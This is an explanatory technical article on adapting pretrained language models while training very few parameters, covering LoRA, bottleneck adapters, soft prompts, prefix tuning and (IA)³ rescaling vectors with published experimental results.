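# Adapting large pretrained models by training very few parameters: soft prompts, control vectors and generated adapters

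## How a pretrained model is adapted, and what training few parameters means

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adapts a large pretrained neural network to a new task or behaviour by training a small number of values while keeping nearly all of the network's own weights fixed. A pretrained language model has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Its weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers set by this training. A frozen model is one whose own weights stay fixed during adaptation.

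The small trained part can modify a model's weights, its input, or its activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes between input and output. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) sort adaptation methods by which of these they modify: fine-tuning modifies the weights, prompting modifies the input, and steering modifies the activations.

The main methods date from 2019 to 2022. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, brought bottleneck adapters from image classification to language models. Prefix tuning, prompt tuning, adapters generated by a second network, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) appeared in 2021, and rescaling vectors followed in 2022.

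### One token through one layer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design but different weights. Given the text "the river bank flooded", a transformer splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding for each one, a learned vector of, say, 4,096 numbers. The embedding for "bank" is the initial value of that token's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

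The first half of a layer is attention, which moves information between tokens. In most recent models layer normalisation comes first: it brings the vector to a standard scale and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Three weight matrices then turn the normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of every token up to and including "bank", and divides each result by the square root of the key's length. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

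attention(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d_k) V

If the key for "river" closely matches the query for "bank", most of the output comes from the value for "river". Several attention heads do this in parallel on slices of the vector. A fourth matrix, the output projection, combines their results into 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

The second half of the layer is the feed-forward block, often called the MLP, which processes each token separately. After another normalisation, one matrix widens the vector, commonly to four times its length. A nonlinear function is applied to the entries, and another matrix shrinks the vector back to 4,096 numbers. The layer adds these to the residual stream too, and the next layer starts from the sum. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Llama 3, a family of open models from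 Meta, has three matrices in the feed-forward block instead of two, which makes seven large matrices per layer.

Each adaptation method acts on one of these parts. A soft prompt places trained vectors in front of the embeddings, and a prefix places them in front of the keys and values in every layer. Rescaling vectors multiply activations inside a layer, and additive vectors usually go into the residual stream. LoRA alters the matrices, and its effect depends on which ones. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) point out in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* that an adapter in the feed-forward block changes a token's own vector directly, whereas one in attention acts through averages over earlier tokens and through the attention weights.

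### What full fine-tuning has to store

Full fine-tuning continues training with every weight free to change. For each weight, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how the error would respond to a small change in that weight. Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, every byte of trained weights therefore needs one more byte for the gradient and two for Adam's averages. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes 16 GB to hold. By this count, training it takes 64 GB, excluding activations.

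Actual totals are higher, at 12 to 20 times the memory of the weights according to the survey. Number format is one reason, since training often keeps gradients and optimiser values in 32-bit numbers (float32), while a model in use needs only the 16-bit format bfloat16 or something smaller (Thinking Machines Lab, *LoRA Without Regret*, 2025).

The memory is freed when training ends, but each new task takes more storage, because every fully fine-tuned model is a complete new copy. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. One copy takes 350 GB, so a hundred tasks take 35 TB. LoRA reduced the task-specific file to 35 MB, so the model and a hundred such files take about 354 GB. It also reduced memory use during training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

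Computation falls much less, because each example still has to run forward through the frozen weights, and gradients still have to pass back through them to reach the trained parts. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications per token: N² for the forward pass, N² to carry the gradient to earlier layers and N² to compute the matrix's own gradient. LoRA removes only the last of these, so Thinking Machines Lab calculates that it needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning.

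An alternative to training is to put instructions or worked examples in the prompt. This needs no computation in advance, and anyone who can write can do it. But the model has to process the extra text with each request, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, and the context window limits how many examples fit. Results also change with the wording of the prompt and the order of the examples, a weakness that both Ostermann and colleagues and Lialin and colleagues stress.

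### Two kinds of adapter

An adapter is a small trained module attached to a frozen model. The bottleneck adapter is an extra pair of thin layers. It takes a vector h of length d, projects it down to a much smaller length m, applies a nonlinear function σ, projects the result back up to length d and adds it to the original:

h′ = h + W_up σ(W_down h + b_down) + b_up

The two matrices have md entries each and the two bias vectors have m and d, which makes 2md + d + m trained values. The "h +" is a skip connection. If the matrices start near zero, the adapter at first passes its input through almost unchanged, so training begins from the pretrained model's behaviour. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail when the adapter initially changed its input too much. They put two adapters in each layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block, each just before the addition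 to the residual stream. They also trained new layer-normalisation values.

The main test used BERT, a Google model with 330 million parameters, on nine language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Full fine-tuning averaged 80.4 and adapters averaged 80.0. Fine-tuning a separate copy of BERT for each task requires nine times BERT's parameters in total, while one BERT with nine sets of adapters requires 1.3 times. The 80.0 average depends on picking the best adapter size, m, for each task; with m fixed at 64, the average was 79.6.

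Bottleneck adapters make the model deeper, and a deeper model is slower. Hu and colleagues measured 20 to 30 percent more delay on a small model, GPT-2 medium, when it handled one short text at a time. LoRA avoids this by changing the existing matrices instead of adding layers. It replaces a frozen weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where A has r rows and as many columns as the input has entries, and B has r columns and as many rows as the output has entries. A therefore compresses the input to r numbers and B expands those r numbers to the size of the output. The inner width r is the rank, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the update. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so W′ equals W when training begins. After training, an operator can compute W′ once and run the model at its original speed, though a merged model then serves only that one task.

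A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 LoRA update to it has 8 × 4,096 values in each of A and B, or 65,536 in total, which is one for every 256 weights. A bottleneck adapter of width 8 on the same vectors has 69,640 parameters, so LoRA updates and bottleneck adapters of equal inner width have about the same number of parameters.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

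The formulas above define what to train. How many values a task needs depends heavily on the kind of training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example outputs. For a prompt x and a reference answer y, it minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), which raises the probability of each answer token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss weights every token equally, so it does not distinguish the step that makes a solution correct from an incidental choice of words, and the trained parameters end up fitting some of both.

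In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and each one receives a reward, for example 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. Policy-gradient methods then raise the probability of all the tokens in an answer in proportion to its reward. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns supervised training into reinforcement learning in steps. It first replaces the reference answers with the model's own correct ones. It then subtracts the average reward for the same prompt, so that training lowers the probability of the tokens in wrong answers. Finally, it samples fresh answers as training goes on and limits how much each update can change the model. The result is GRPO, a widely used method for training models to reason.

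A reference answer carries information in every token, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a model samples 32 answers to each of 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards carry at most 320,000 bits in total. The smallest ordinary LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with rank 1 on every matrix, has far more trained values than that, about 3 million.

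Tan and colleagues tested this kind of argument. They trained the same small LoRA adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions with supervised training and with GRPO, to about the same accuracy, and estimated how much information each version stored about those particular examples. The supervised adapter stored about 193 bits and the GRPO adapter about 57. In a second task, they planted secret two-digit codes among the training answers. Supervised training stored 92 percent of the information in the codes and GRPO stored none, because the model rarely produced the codes by chance and so earned little reward for them. The one-bit limit stops applying in cases like the additions, where the model could already solve most of the problems and GRPO stored some of the answers that the model kept producing and being rewarded for.

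*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extreme case. Its variant of LoRA builds matrices from fixed parts, some taken from the pretrained weights and some random, and trains only a few numbers that set how the parts are mixed. Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76 to 91 percent. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers raised it to 83 percent.

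Part of that 15-point gain probably comes from answer format and test set-up. In a second set of experiments, with an untrained baseline taken from other work, the same model starts at 88.2 percent on the same problems and reaches 91.8 with 13 trained values. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and had to change only its style. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained values as Qwen models, and all the tests were in mathematics. The contrast with supervised training is still large. For one pass over 5,000 supervised examples, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found LoRA ranks of 8 and 16 clearly too small, with gains levelling off near rank 64.

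### Few trained, few stored, few changed

"Few parameters" can refer to the values that training adjusts, the values that must be stored for each task, or the weights that end up different. In the LoRA example above, training adjusts 65,536 values, and only these need to be stored. But the product BA generally has no zero entries, so adding it changes all 16.8 million weights of the matrix. If the update is merged into the model before saving, the stored file is as large as the original.

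Intrinsic SAID trains one short vector and uses a fixed transformation to spread it over every weight of the model. The resulting file is tiny, but Lialin and colleagues list the method as saving no memory during training. Diff pruning instead trains a change and a gate for every weight, which is twice as many values as the model has, and then keeps only a few of the changes.

Training may change few weights even when none are frozen. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after such training and found that reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6 to 15 percent unchanged. The reinforcement learning updates change few entries but have nearly full rank, whereas a LoRA update changes every entry and has very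 low rank. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the comparison on newer models with a test better suited to bfloat16, and found a smaller but still clear difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | Values trained, as a share of the model | Weights changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.01–0.5% | about 30% | Lialin and colleagues |
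| Intrinsic SAID | 0.001–0.1% | 100% | Lialin and colleagues |
| Diff pruning | 200% | 0.5% | Lialin and colleagues |
| Full fine-tuning, supervised | 100% | 81–99% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 100% | 8–64% | Zhu and colleagues |

The 30 percent figure for LoRA is roughly the share of a standard layer's weights that are in its attention matrices, where early work applied LoRA. If LoRA were applied to every matrix, the figure would be close to 100 percent.

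The last row depends on how the computer stores numbers. A bfloat16 weight stays the same if the change is smaller than about 1/256 of its size, and according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the low learning rates usual in reinforcement learning keep most changes below that limit. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that single training steps of a 30-billion-parameter model changed about 0.6 percent of the weights in bfloat16 and more than 99 percent in float32. Rounding may not fully explain why so few bfloat16 weights change, because the training software accumulates small changes in float32, where they could add up to one large enough to appear in bfloat16. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning also makes its larger changes in the same regions of a given model, whatever the training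 data. They found considerable overlap between the weights that changed in five separately trained versions of one model.

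## Training a soft prompt

A soft prompt replaces the token embeddings of an ordinary prompt with trained vectors that need not match any token's embedding. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tested the simplest version and called it prompt tuning.

The model first embeds the n tokens of the input, which gives a matrix X with n rows and e columns, where e is the model's width. The soft prompt is another matrix, P, with p rows of the same width. Putting P in front of X makes a sequence of p + n vectors, which the frozen model processes like any other. Training looks for the P that makes the target text Y most probable, summed over the training examples:

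P* = argmax_P Σ log p(Y | [P; X])

The optimiser changes P and nothing else.

Lester and colleagues worked with T5, a family of Google models in five sizes up to 11 billion parameters. T5 has one stack of layers that processes the input and another that generates the output. It treats every task as text generation, so in classification Y is the name of the right class. The standard prompt had 100 tokens. They trained it for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 examples, at a constant learning rate of 0.3 (full fine-tuning used 0.001), and kept the version of the prompt that scored best on the development set. In the largest model e is 4,096, so a 5-token prompt has 20,480 trained values and the standard prompt has 409,600.

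The test was SuperGLUE, a set of eight English language-understanding tasks, with a separate prompt for each. Soft prompts scored lower than full fine-tuning in the smaller models and matched it only at 11 billion parameters. They outperformed text prompts at much smaller sizes. T5-Large with a soft prompt beat GPT-3 with a written prompt, although GPT-3 is over 220 times larger. Su, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-efficient Tuning*, also found that differences between tuning methods shrink in larger models. They compared soft prompts, adapters, LoRA, bias-only training and full fine-tuning on 11 tasks, and the standard deviation between the methods' average scores fell from 2.75 points in the smallest T5 to 1.72 in the largest. These models are now old, and the 11-billion-parameter threshold is specific to T5 on SuperGLUE.

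### Length, starting values and pretraining

Lester and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. For prompt length, they tried 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 tokens. Most models needed more than one token to do well but gained little beyond 20. The larger models did slightly worse past 100. The 11-billion-parameter model gave strong results even with a single token, which is 4,096 trained values. They take this to mean that a larger model needs less signal to produce a given behaviour.

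They compared three kinds of starting values: random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of words drawn from the 5,000 most common tokens, and the embeddings of the class labels, with common words filling the rest of the prompt. Class labels worked best and random numbers lagged behind. The differences were large in the smaller models but disappeared at 11 billion parameters.

Pretraining mattered for a reason specific to T5. The model learned from texts with missing spans, each replaced by a special marker, and its target output listed the missing spans, always starting with a marker. It had therefore never read or written ordinary unbroken text. Full fine-tuning easily removes the tendency to start with a marker, but a soft prompt has to overcome it while the weights that produce it stay fixed. Adding a marker to the new task's targets helped little. Further pretraining the model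 to continue plain text did work. This ran for up to 100,000 steps, a tenth of the original pretraining, and only has to be done once for all later tasks. Here too, the choice mattered less for the largest model, which gave strong results even without the extra pretraining.

### New domains, and several prompts at once

Training a soft prompt doesn't change the model's general knowledge of language, so Lester and colleagues expected it to overfit less than full fine-tuning. They trained with each method on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested on six other question-answering sets without further training. Most of the soft prompt's advantage came from TextbookQA, which uses school textbooks, where it scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning scored 54.3. On the other five sets, the soft prompt's score differed from full fine-tuning's by −1.8 to +1.2 points, averaging about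 zero.

In a second test, on paraphrase detection, prompts trained on pairs of questions from Quora reached 76.3 percent accuracy on pairs of news sentences, against 73.1 percent for full fine-tuning. The two methods were nearly equal when trained on the news sentences and tested on the Quora questions. Soft prompts may therefore transfer better than full fine-tuning, but the evidence is thin.

Combining prompts also takes little storage. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each SuperGLUE task on the same frozen 11-billion-parameter model. To answer a question, they put five copies of the question in one batch, each preceded by a different prompt, and took a majority vote. The five prompts averaged 90.5 on SuperGLUE, the best prompt for each task gave 91.0, and the vote gave 91.3. Five fully fine-tuned models would have needed 42 GiB of storage each. The absolute scores are probably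 a little high, because the same development sets were also used to pick the checkpoints.

### Prefix tuning: trained vectors in every layer

A soft prompt is added only at the model's input, and the frozen layers compute the keys and values at its positions. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained those keys and values directly in every layer. In a model that reads from left to right, every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, made up of the keys and values the model would compute from it, but most prefixes can't be produced by any soft prompt. A prefix also needs more parameters. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, with keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, so one prefix position has 49,152 trained parameters, compared with 1,024 for one soft-prompt token.

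Li and Liang measured how much the additional layers contribute. In one task, GPT-2 medium had to turn a small table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written references. A prefix of about 250,000 values (0.1 percent of the model) scored 69.7. Training only the input vectors scored 62.2 with 10 positions and 61.9 with 20, so a longer soft prompt did not make up the difference. Full fine-tuning scored 68.2, and adapters of the same size as the prefix scored 66.3.

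The prefix did less well at summarising news articles. With 2 percent of the parameters, it scored 36.05 on ROUGE-L, another overlap measure, while full fine-tuning scored 37.25. Li and Liang suggest several possible reasons, including that the articles are 17 times longer than the tables. The best prefix length was 10 positions for the restaurant tables and 200 for the summaries. Beyond those lengths, the training loss kept falling but test scores slipped, a sign of overfitting.

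The prefix had its clearest advantage with little data, beating full fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average with 50 to 500 training examples. In this range, starting the prefix from the activations of real words, even irrelevant ones such as "elephant", worked much better than starting from random numbers. The prefix also did better than full fine-tuning on topics absent from training, scoring 45.6 BLEU against 27.7 in GPT-2 medium. The lead was smaller in GPT-2 large, at 47.7 against 43.1. Adapters generalised about as well as the prefix, so the benefit probably comes from keeping the pretrained weights frozen rather than from the prefix itself.

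Training a prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and the initial values. Li and Liang therefore trained a smaller matrix and a feed-forward network that computes the prefix from it. After training, they kept the prefix and discarded the network. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) attributes the benefit to structure that the prefix's keys and values share under this arrangement. Lester and colleagues could train soft prompts directly. They also see an advantage in acting only at the input, because the layers above can then adjust the prompt's vectors to each example, whereas a prefix is the same for every example.

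### What a prefix can do to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argue that prefixes have a limit which follows from the attention formula. Take one attention head and a prefix of one position, with key k_p and value v_p. The softmax divides a fixed total of attention, so the prefix gets its share, λ, at the expense of the text:

λ = exp(q·k_p/√d) / (exp(q·k_p/√d) + Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d))

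output′ = (1 − λ) · output + λ · v_p

Suppose that "bank" gives 60 percent of its attention to "river", 30 percent to itself and 10 percent to "the". If a prefix takes half of the total, those shares fall to 30, 15 and 5 percent, but the ratios between them stay the same. The output moves towards v_p, a vector that does not depend on the text. Full fine-tuning can change the ratios because it can change the query and key matrices.

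A longer prefix offers more directions in which to push the output. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) describes a prefix as similar to an adapter running in parallel with each attention head. In a model of width 4,096 with 32 heads, 128 positions are in principle enough to move a head's output in any direction. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the heads spread their attention over the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input, so most of those directions went unused. They suspect that two roles conflict during training, since each prefix vector has to attract attention and also set the direction of the push.

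Petrov and colleagues tested a small transformer that had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix tuning did not, because the attention head kept attending to the smallest numbers first. The small number of trained parameters cannot fully explain this failure, since fine-tuning the same number of weights can be enough to learn a new task. They conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but may be unable to teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

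One reply is that the fixed ratios hold only within a single layer, and a prefix in a lower layer changes the queries, keys and values of the layers above it (*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, 2026). Wang, Chen and colleagues measured this in large models in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) and found that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably but still performed badly. With one training example per class, prefix tuning of Llama 2 7B scored 21.3 percent on BIG-Bench tasks, compared with 67.4 percent for LoRA. For Qwen2.5 3B, the scores were 52.0 and 61.4 percent.

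Wang and colleagues blame the softmax that the prefix and input share. λ grows with the length of the prefix relative to the input, so a long prefix reduces the input's influence and a long input leaves the prefix with little. This is a drawback for models that write long chains of reasoning. They take the prefix out of the softmax and instead add a separate term to the head's output, φ(q)ᵀM, where M is a trained matrix and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. This raised the BIG-Bench scores to 71.2 and 76.6. The new term is also more flexible than a prefix, so the gain does not prove that the softmax was the only problem.

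Other replies prove that prompts can, in principle, do almost anything. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that a suitable prompt can steer to approximate any reasonably smooth function from sequences to sequences. A later proof by Petrov and others, reviewed in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), needs only one attention head. But these proofs use weights chosen for the purpose, and as *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) points out, pretraining is not guaranteed to find such weights or even come near them. The proofs also don't show that gradient descent would find the right prompt. They are compatible with the sorting experiment, where the weights came from training on a different task.

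Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) also derive a limit on prompting in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts from the mix of tasks in its training and uses the prompt as evidence to narrow this down. Suppose a network has learned to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. A suitable run of tosses can make it predict as if the coin lands heads 20 percent of the time, but none can make it predict as if the coin has one of exactly two biases, say 20 or 80 percent, because more evidence only concentrates its estimate around a single value. Tuning the weights can overcome this limit.

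Soft prompts only partly fit the Bayesian picture, because their vectors are not possible observations. Genewein and colleagues found that they can be effective even in untrained networks, which have no pretrained skills to elicit. So although soft prompts mostly elicit existing skills in large models, they do not always work this way.

### Signs of a failed run

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) report the results that contrast most sharply with Lester's success, in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. They wanted a method that works with 20 to 70 examples per task, and compared several on T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model made by training T5 further on many tasks. Prompt tuning with 10 or 100 vectors never reached reasonable accuracy, even though they tried various settings to match the earlier results. Validation scores "could fluctuate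 wildly" during training, which they took as a hint of optimisation problems. They mainly attributed the difference from earlier results to their use of a different model and different datasets.

The set-ups also differ in other ways. At 3 billion parameters, Lester's own prompts still performed worse than full fine-tuning. Lester's runs processed 960,000 examples, counting repeats, while Liu and colleagues' default run processed 8,000. No experiment separates these causes. The shortage of examples is probably not the only cause, because Liu and colleagues cite another group that had made few-shot prompt tuning work on a model with similar multitask training.

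Lester and colleagues saw a different failure in the T5 models that had only learned to fill gaps. On many tasks, the three middle-sized models never learned to produce a legal class label. They copied pieces of the input or wrote nothing, and so scored 0 percent, below even the smallest model. Repeated runs gave much the same result, so chance did not explain the failure. A score of zero on a classification task looks like total ignorance unless you read the raw outputs and see that the model is not answering in the required form. Some scoring methods hide the problem completely. Liu and colleagues, for instance, picked the most probable of the allowed labels, so an illegal answer could never appear.

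### Whether anyone can read a soft prompt

Failures would be easier to diagnose if people could read the meaning of a trained prompt. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words closest to each trained vector. The nearest five were usually related in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", which does not happen with random vectors. Class labels were often among the neighbours, even when the prompt had started from random numbers. Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions of which about a fifth concern nature and science, had many neighbours like "science" and "engineering". But the words made no sense as an instruction when read in order, and in long prompts several positions had the same neighbours.

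Five years later, the vectors still can't be read directly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, study their geometry instead. They treat the vectors as a cloud of points and measure how the points connect into clusters and loops at different distances. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, accuracy was higher when the clusters were more persistent (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower when the overall structure was more complex (−0.81). Both measures and accuracy change during training, so the correlations may reflect little more than training progress.

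Huang and colleagues also turned the pattern into an extra training loss. With this loss, Gemma needed 62 iterations instead of 118 to fit ten training examples of school mathematics problems, and its test accuracy rose from 14.2 to 20.5 percent. The best competing method reached 19.8 percent, a difference of less than one question on the 100-question test. None of these findings show what a given prompt makes the model do.

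### Soft prompts between image and text

The method has since been applied to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, uses it to adapt a frozen Qwen3-VL-8B to find objects in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs and medical scans. For each of 20 domains, training adjusts one to three vectors, an average of 7,168 values, using ten labelled images.

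This method departs from the recipe for language models in two ways. First, the vectors sit between the image and the text, where they can attend to the whole image and every word of the text can attend to them. A vector at the very front has nothing to attend to. In tests on eight datasets, the middle position averaged 10.0 and the front position 8.4 in mean average precision, which measures how well the predicted boxes match the real objects on a scale from 0 to 100. Second, every vector starts as the embedding of a single space character, so the prompt changes almost nothing at first. Class names, the best starting point in Lester's experiments, were among the less reliable choices here. The proposed explanation is that they alter the request from the start, so training first has to undo that change.

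Over all 20 domains, the soft prompts scored 14.2, the same as the best of six LoRA ranks, which had 174.6 million trained values. The best automatic search for a text prompt scored 12.5, and hand-written instructions scored 11.3. Most of these numbers come from single runs, and results vary by 20 to 28 percent with the random seed, so the comparison with LoRA supports only a tie. On a dental dataset, every method scored close to zero, as one would expect if the model had no relevant skill to bring out.

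These prompts can be partly translated into words. The experimenters asked the model, with the soft prompt included, to describe the objects it was detecting in each training image, and then to condense the descriptions into one written instruction. Used alone, that instruction did about as well as the best automatic search, so it recovers only some of the vectors' effect. The vectors also work unchanged in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, where they added 0.8 points. However, the experimenters chose where to place the vectors for that test using scores on the test images, which somewhat inflates the result.

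Soft prompts had mixed results on π0.5, a robot-control model. With vectors placed only at the front of the input, the model succeeded in 1.7 percent of attempts. Vectors that also reached the part of the network that produces movements matched or beat LoRA on two tasks the model could barely do before. On a third task, which the model already did competently, the soft prompt interfered with that skill, while LoRA improved it.

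### Soft prompts that widen exploration

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems tends to make a model's answers more alike. The average answer improves, but the chance that at least one of several attempts is right may stall or fall. In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) try to counter this by training several soft prompts for one frozen model, each meant to produce a different way of reasoning. They call the prompts prefixes, though the vectors enter only at the input.

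Each prompt starts from a written strategy. One tells the model to set up equations and solve them exactly, and another to split the problem into cases. The model then answers every training problem four times with each of two prompts, and GRPO updates the prompts. The reward for an answer y to a problem x, written with prompt z, is

R(x, y) + 0.01 · log q(z | x, y)

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term comes from a small classifier, q, that takes the problem and the answer and predicts which prompt was used. The term subtracts about 0.007 when q does no better than chance because the two prompts produce indistinguishable answers, and almost nothing when the answers are easy to tell apart. Training therefore mainly rewards correct answers, with a slight preference for keeping the prompts different.

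Xu and colleagues trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B on the MATH-500 and AMC benchmarks. "Any of 4" is the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts, and "average" is the percentage of all attempts that were correct.

| Method | MATH-500, any of 4 | MATH-500, average | AMC, any of 4 | AMC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
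| Frozen model | 52.0 | 30.0 | 54.1 | 22.8 |
| Written strategies, untrained | 51.2 | 27.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Soft prompts, GRPO | 57.6 | 43.5 | 70.6 | 39.6 |
| Soft prompts, GRPO and diversity term | 69.2 | 50.5 | 71.1 | 38.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, GRPO | 69.2 | 59.8 | 16.8 | 9.8 |

On MATH-500, the diversity term raises the chance of at least one correct answer by 11.6 points, making it as high as with full fine-tuning, although the soft prompts' average answer is still worse. On AMC, most of the gain comes from the written strategies, before any training. Full fine-tuning scores far below the frozen model on AMC, both here and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but not with an 8-billion-parameter one, so AMC is a poor basis for comparing the methods. On MATH-500, the diversity term adds 10.6 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 0.8 with the 8-billion-parameter one, where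 full fine-tuning stays well ahead of the soft prompts, at 74.2 against 67.2.

Xu and colleagues also trained soft prompts on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with supervised examples. With these prompts, the model averaged 28.5 percent on MATH-500, below the frozen model's 32.9 percent, while a single soft prompt trained by reinforcement learning reached 40.3 percent. The method still depends on good written strategies to start from, which may need rewriting for each new field, and it did little to improve how well the model follows general instructions.

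## Rescaling activations with learned vectors

A rescaling vector multiplies a model's activations entry by entry. The best-known method of this kind is (IA)³, short for "Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations". Liu and colleagues designed it after prompt tuning failed in their experiments with 20 to 70 examples per task. Other methods did better, but with them one copy of the model could not easily process a batch that mixed several tasks.

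(IA)³ trains three vectors in each layer. One, l_k, multiplies the keys, and another, l_v, multiplies the values:

attention(q, K, V) = softmax(q(l_k ⊙ K)ᵀ / √d_k)(l_v ⊙ V)

The third, l_ff, multiplies the widened vector inside the feed-forward block:

FF(x) = W₂(l_ff ⊙ γ(W₁x))

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, γ is the block's nonlinear function, and W₁ and W₂ are its frozen matrices. Every token gets the same three vectors. In early trials, Liu and colleagues found it unnecessary to rescale the other activations. All entries start at 1, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training then amplifies an activation by raising its entry above 1, or damps it by lowering the entry.

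The vector l_k can change how a layer divides its attention between the tokens of the text, which a prefix can't do. Suppose the query for "bank" is (1, 1), the key for "river" is (2, 0) and the key for "the" is (0, 2). Both dot products are 2, so the two words get equal attention. If l_k is (1.5, 0.5), the products become 3 and 1, and "river" gets more attention. But rescaling can't move information from one entry of an activation vector to another, and an entry of zero always stays zero.

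### Folding the vectors in or keeping them apart

Each of the three multiplications happens next to a multiplication by a weight matrix, so an operator can combine the two permanently. For the keys,

l_k ⊙ (W_K x) = (l_k ⊙ W_K)x

where l_k ⊙ W_K means that each row of the key matrix is multiplied by the matching entry of l_k. The values work the same way. Lialin and colleagues count l_ff as a remaining cost, but it can go into W₂, by multiplying each column by the matching entry. Hugging Face's *IA3*, the documentation for a widely used fine-tuning library, accordingly lists no added delay after merging. Like a model with LoRA merged in, the folded model serves only one task.

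To serve several tasks at once, the operator leaves the weights unchanged and stores the vectors separately. A mixed-task batch might include one request to detect whether a customer is complaining and another to decide whether one sentence implies another. The model multiplies the activations for both requests by the same frozen matrix, then rescales each result with its own task's vector, a step that takes very little compute.

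LoRA is harder to use in this way because each request needs its own pair of matrices. Wen and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Batched Low-Rank Adaptation of Foundation Models*, measured the effect on speed with StarCoder, a family of code-writing models with up to 15 billion parameters. Their alternative multiplies each frozen matrix, entry by entry, by a low-rank matrix. At rank 1, this is equivalent to rescaling both the inputs and the outputs of the frozen matrix, and the method processed more than three times as many tokens per second as a simple batched version of LoRA. By rank 8, LoRA was faster on the largest model. Wen and Chaudhuri call (IA)³ a "rank 0.5" case of their method because it rescales only one side of each matrix.

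Serving software has since come to favour LoRA. According to Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026), vLLM, a popular program for serving models, loads only LoRA checkpoints. Hugging Face has started to let users convert other adapters into LoRA. For (IA)³, conversion would usually be approximate, because rescaling the rows of a matrix generally produces a full-rank change.

### How many values (IA)³ trains

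Liu and colleagues used T0, the multitask version of T5. Like T5, it has two stacks of layers, an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. An encoder of L layers needs L(d_k + d_v + d_ff) learned parameters, where d_k and d_v now count the entries of the keys and values across all attention heads. Each decoder layer has two attention mechanisms, one over the text written so far and one over the encoder's output, so a decoder of L layers needs L(2d_k + 2d_v + d_ff).

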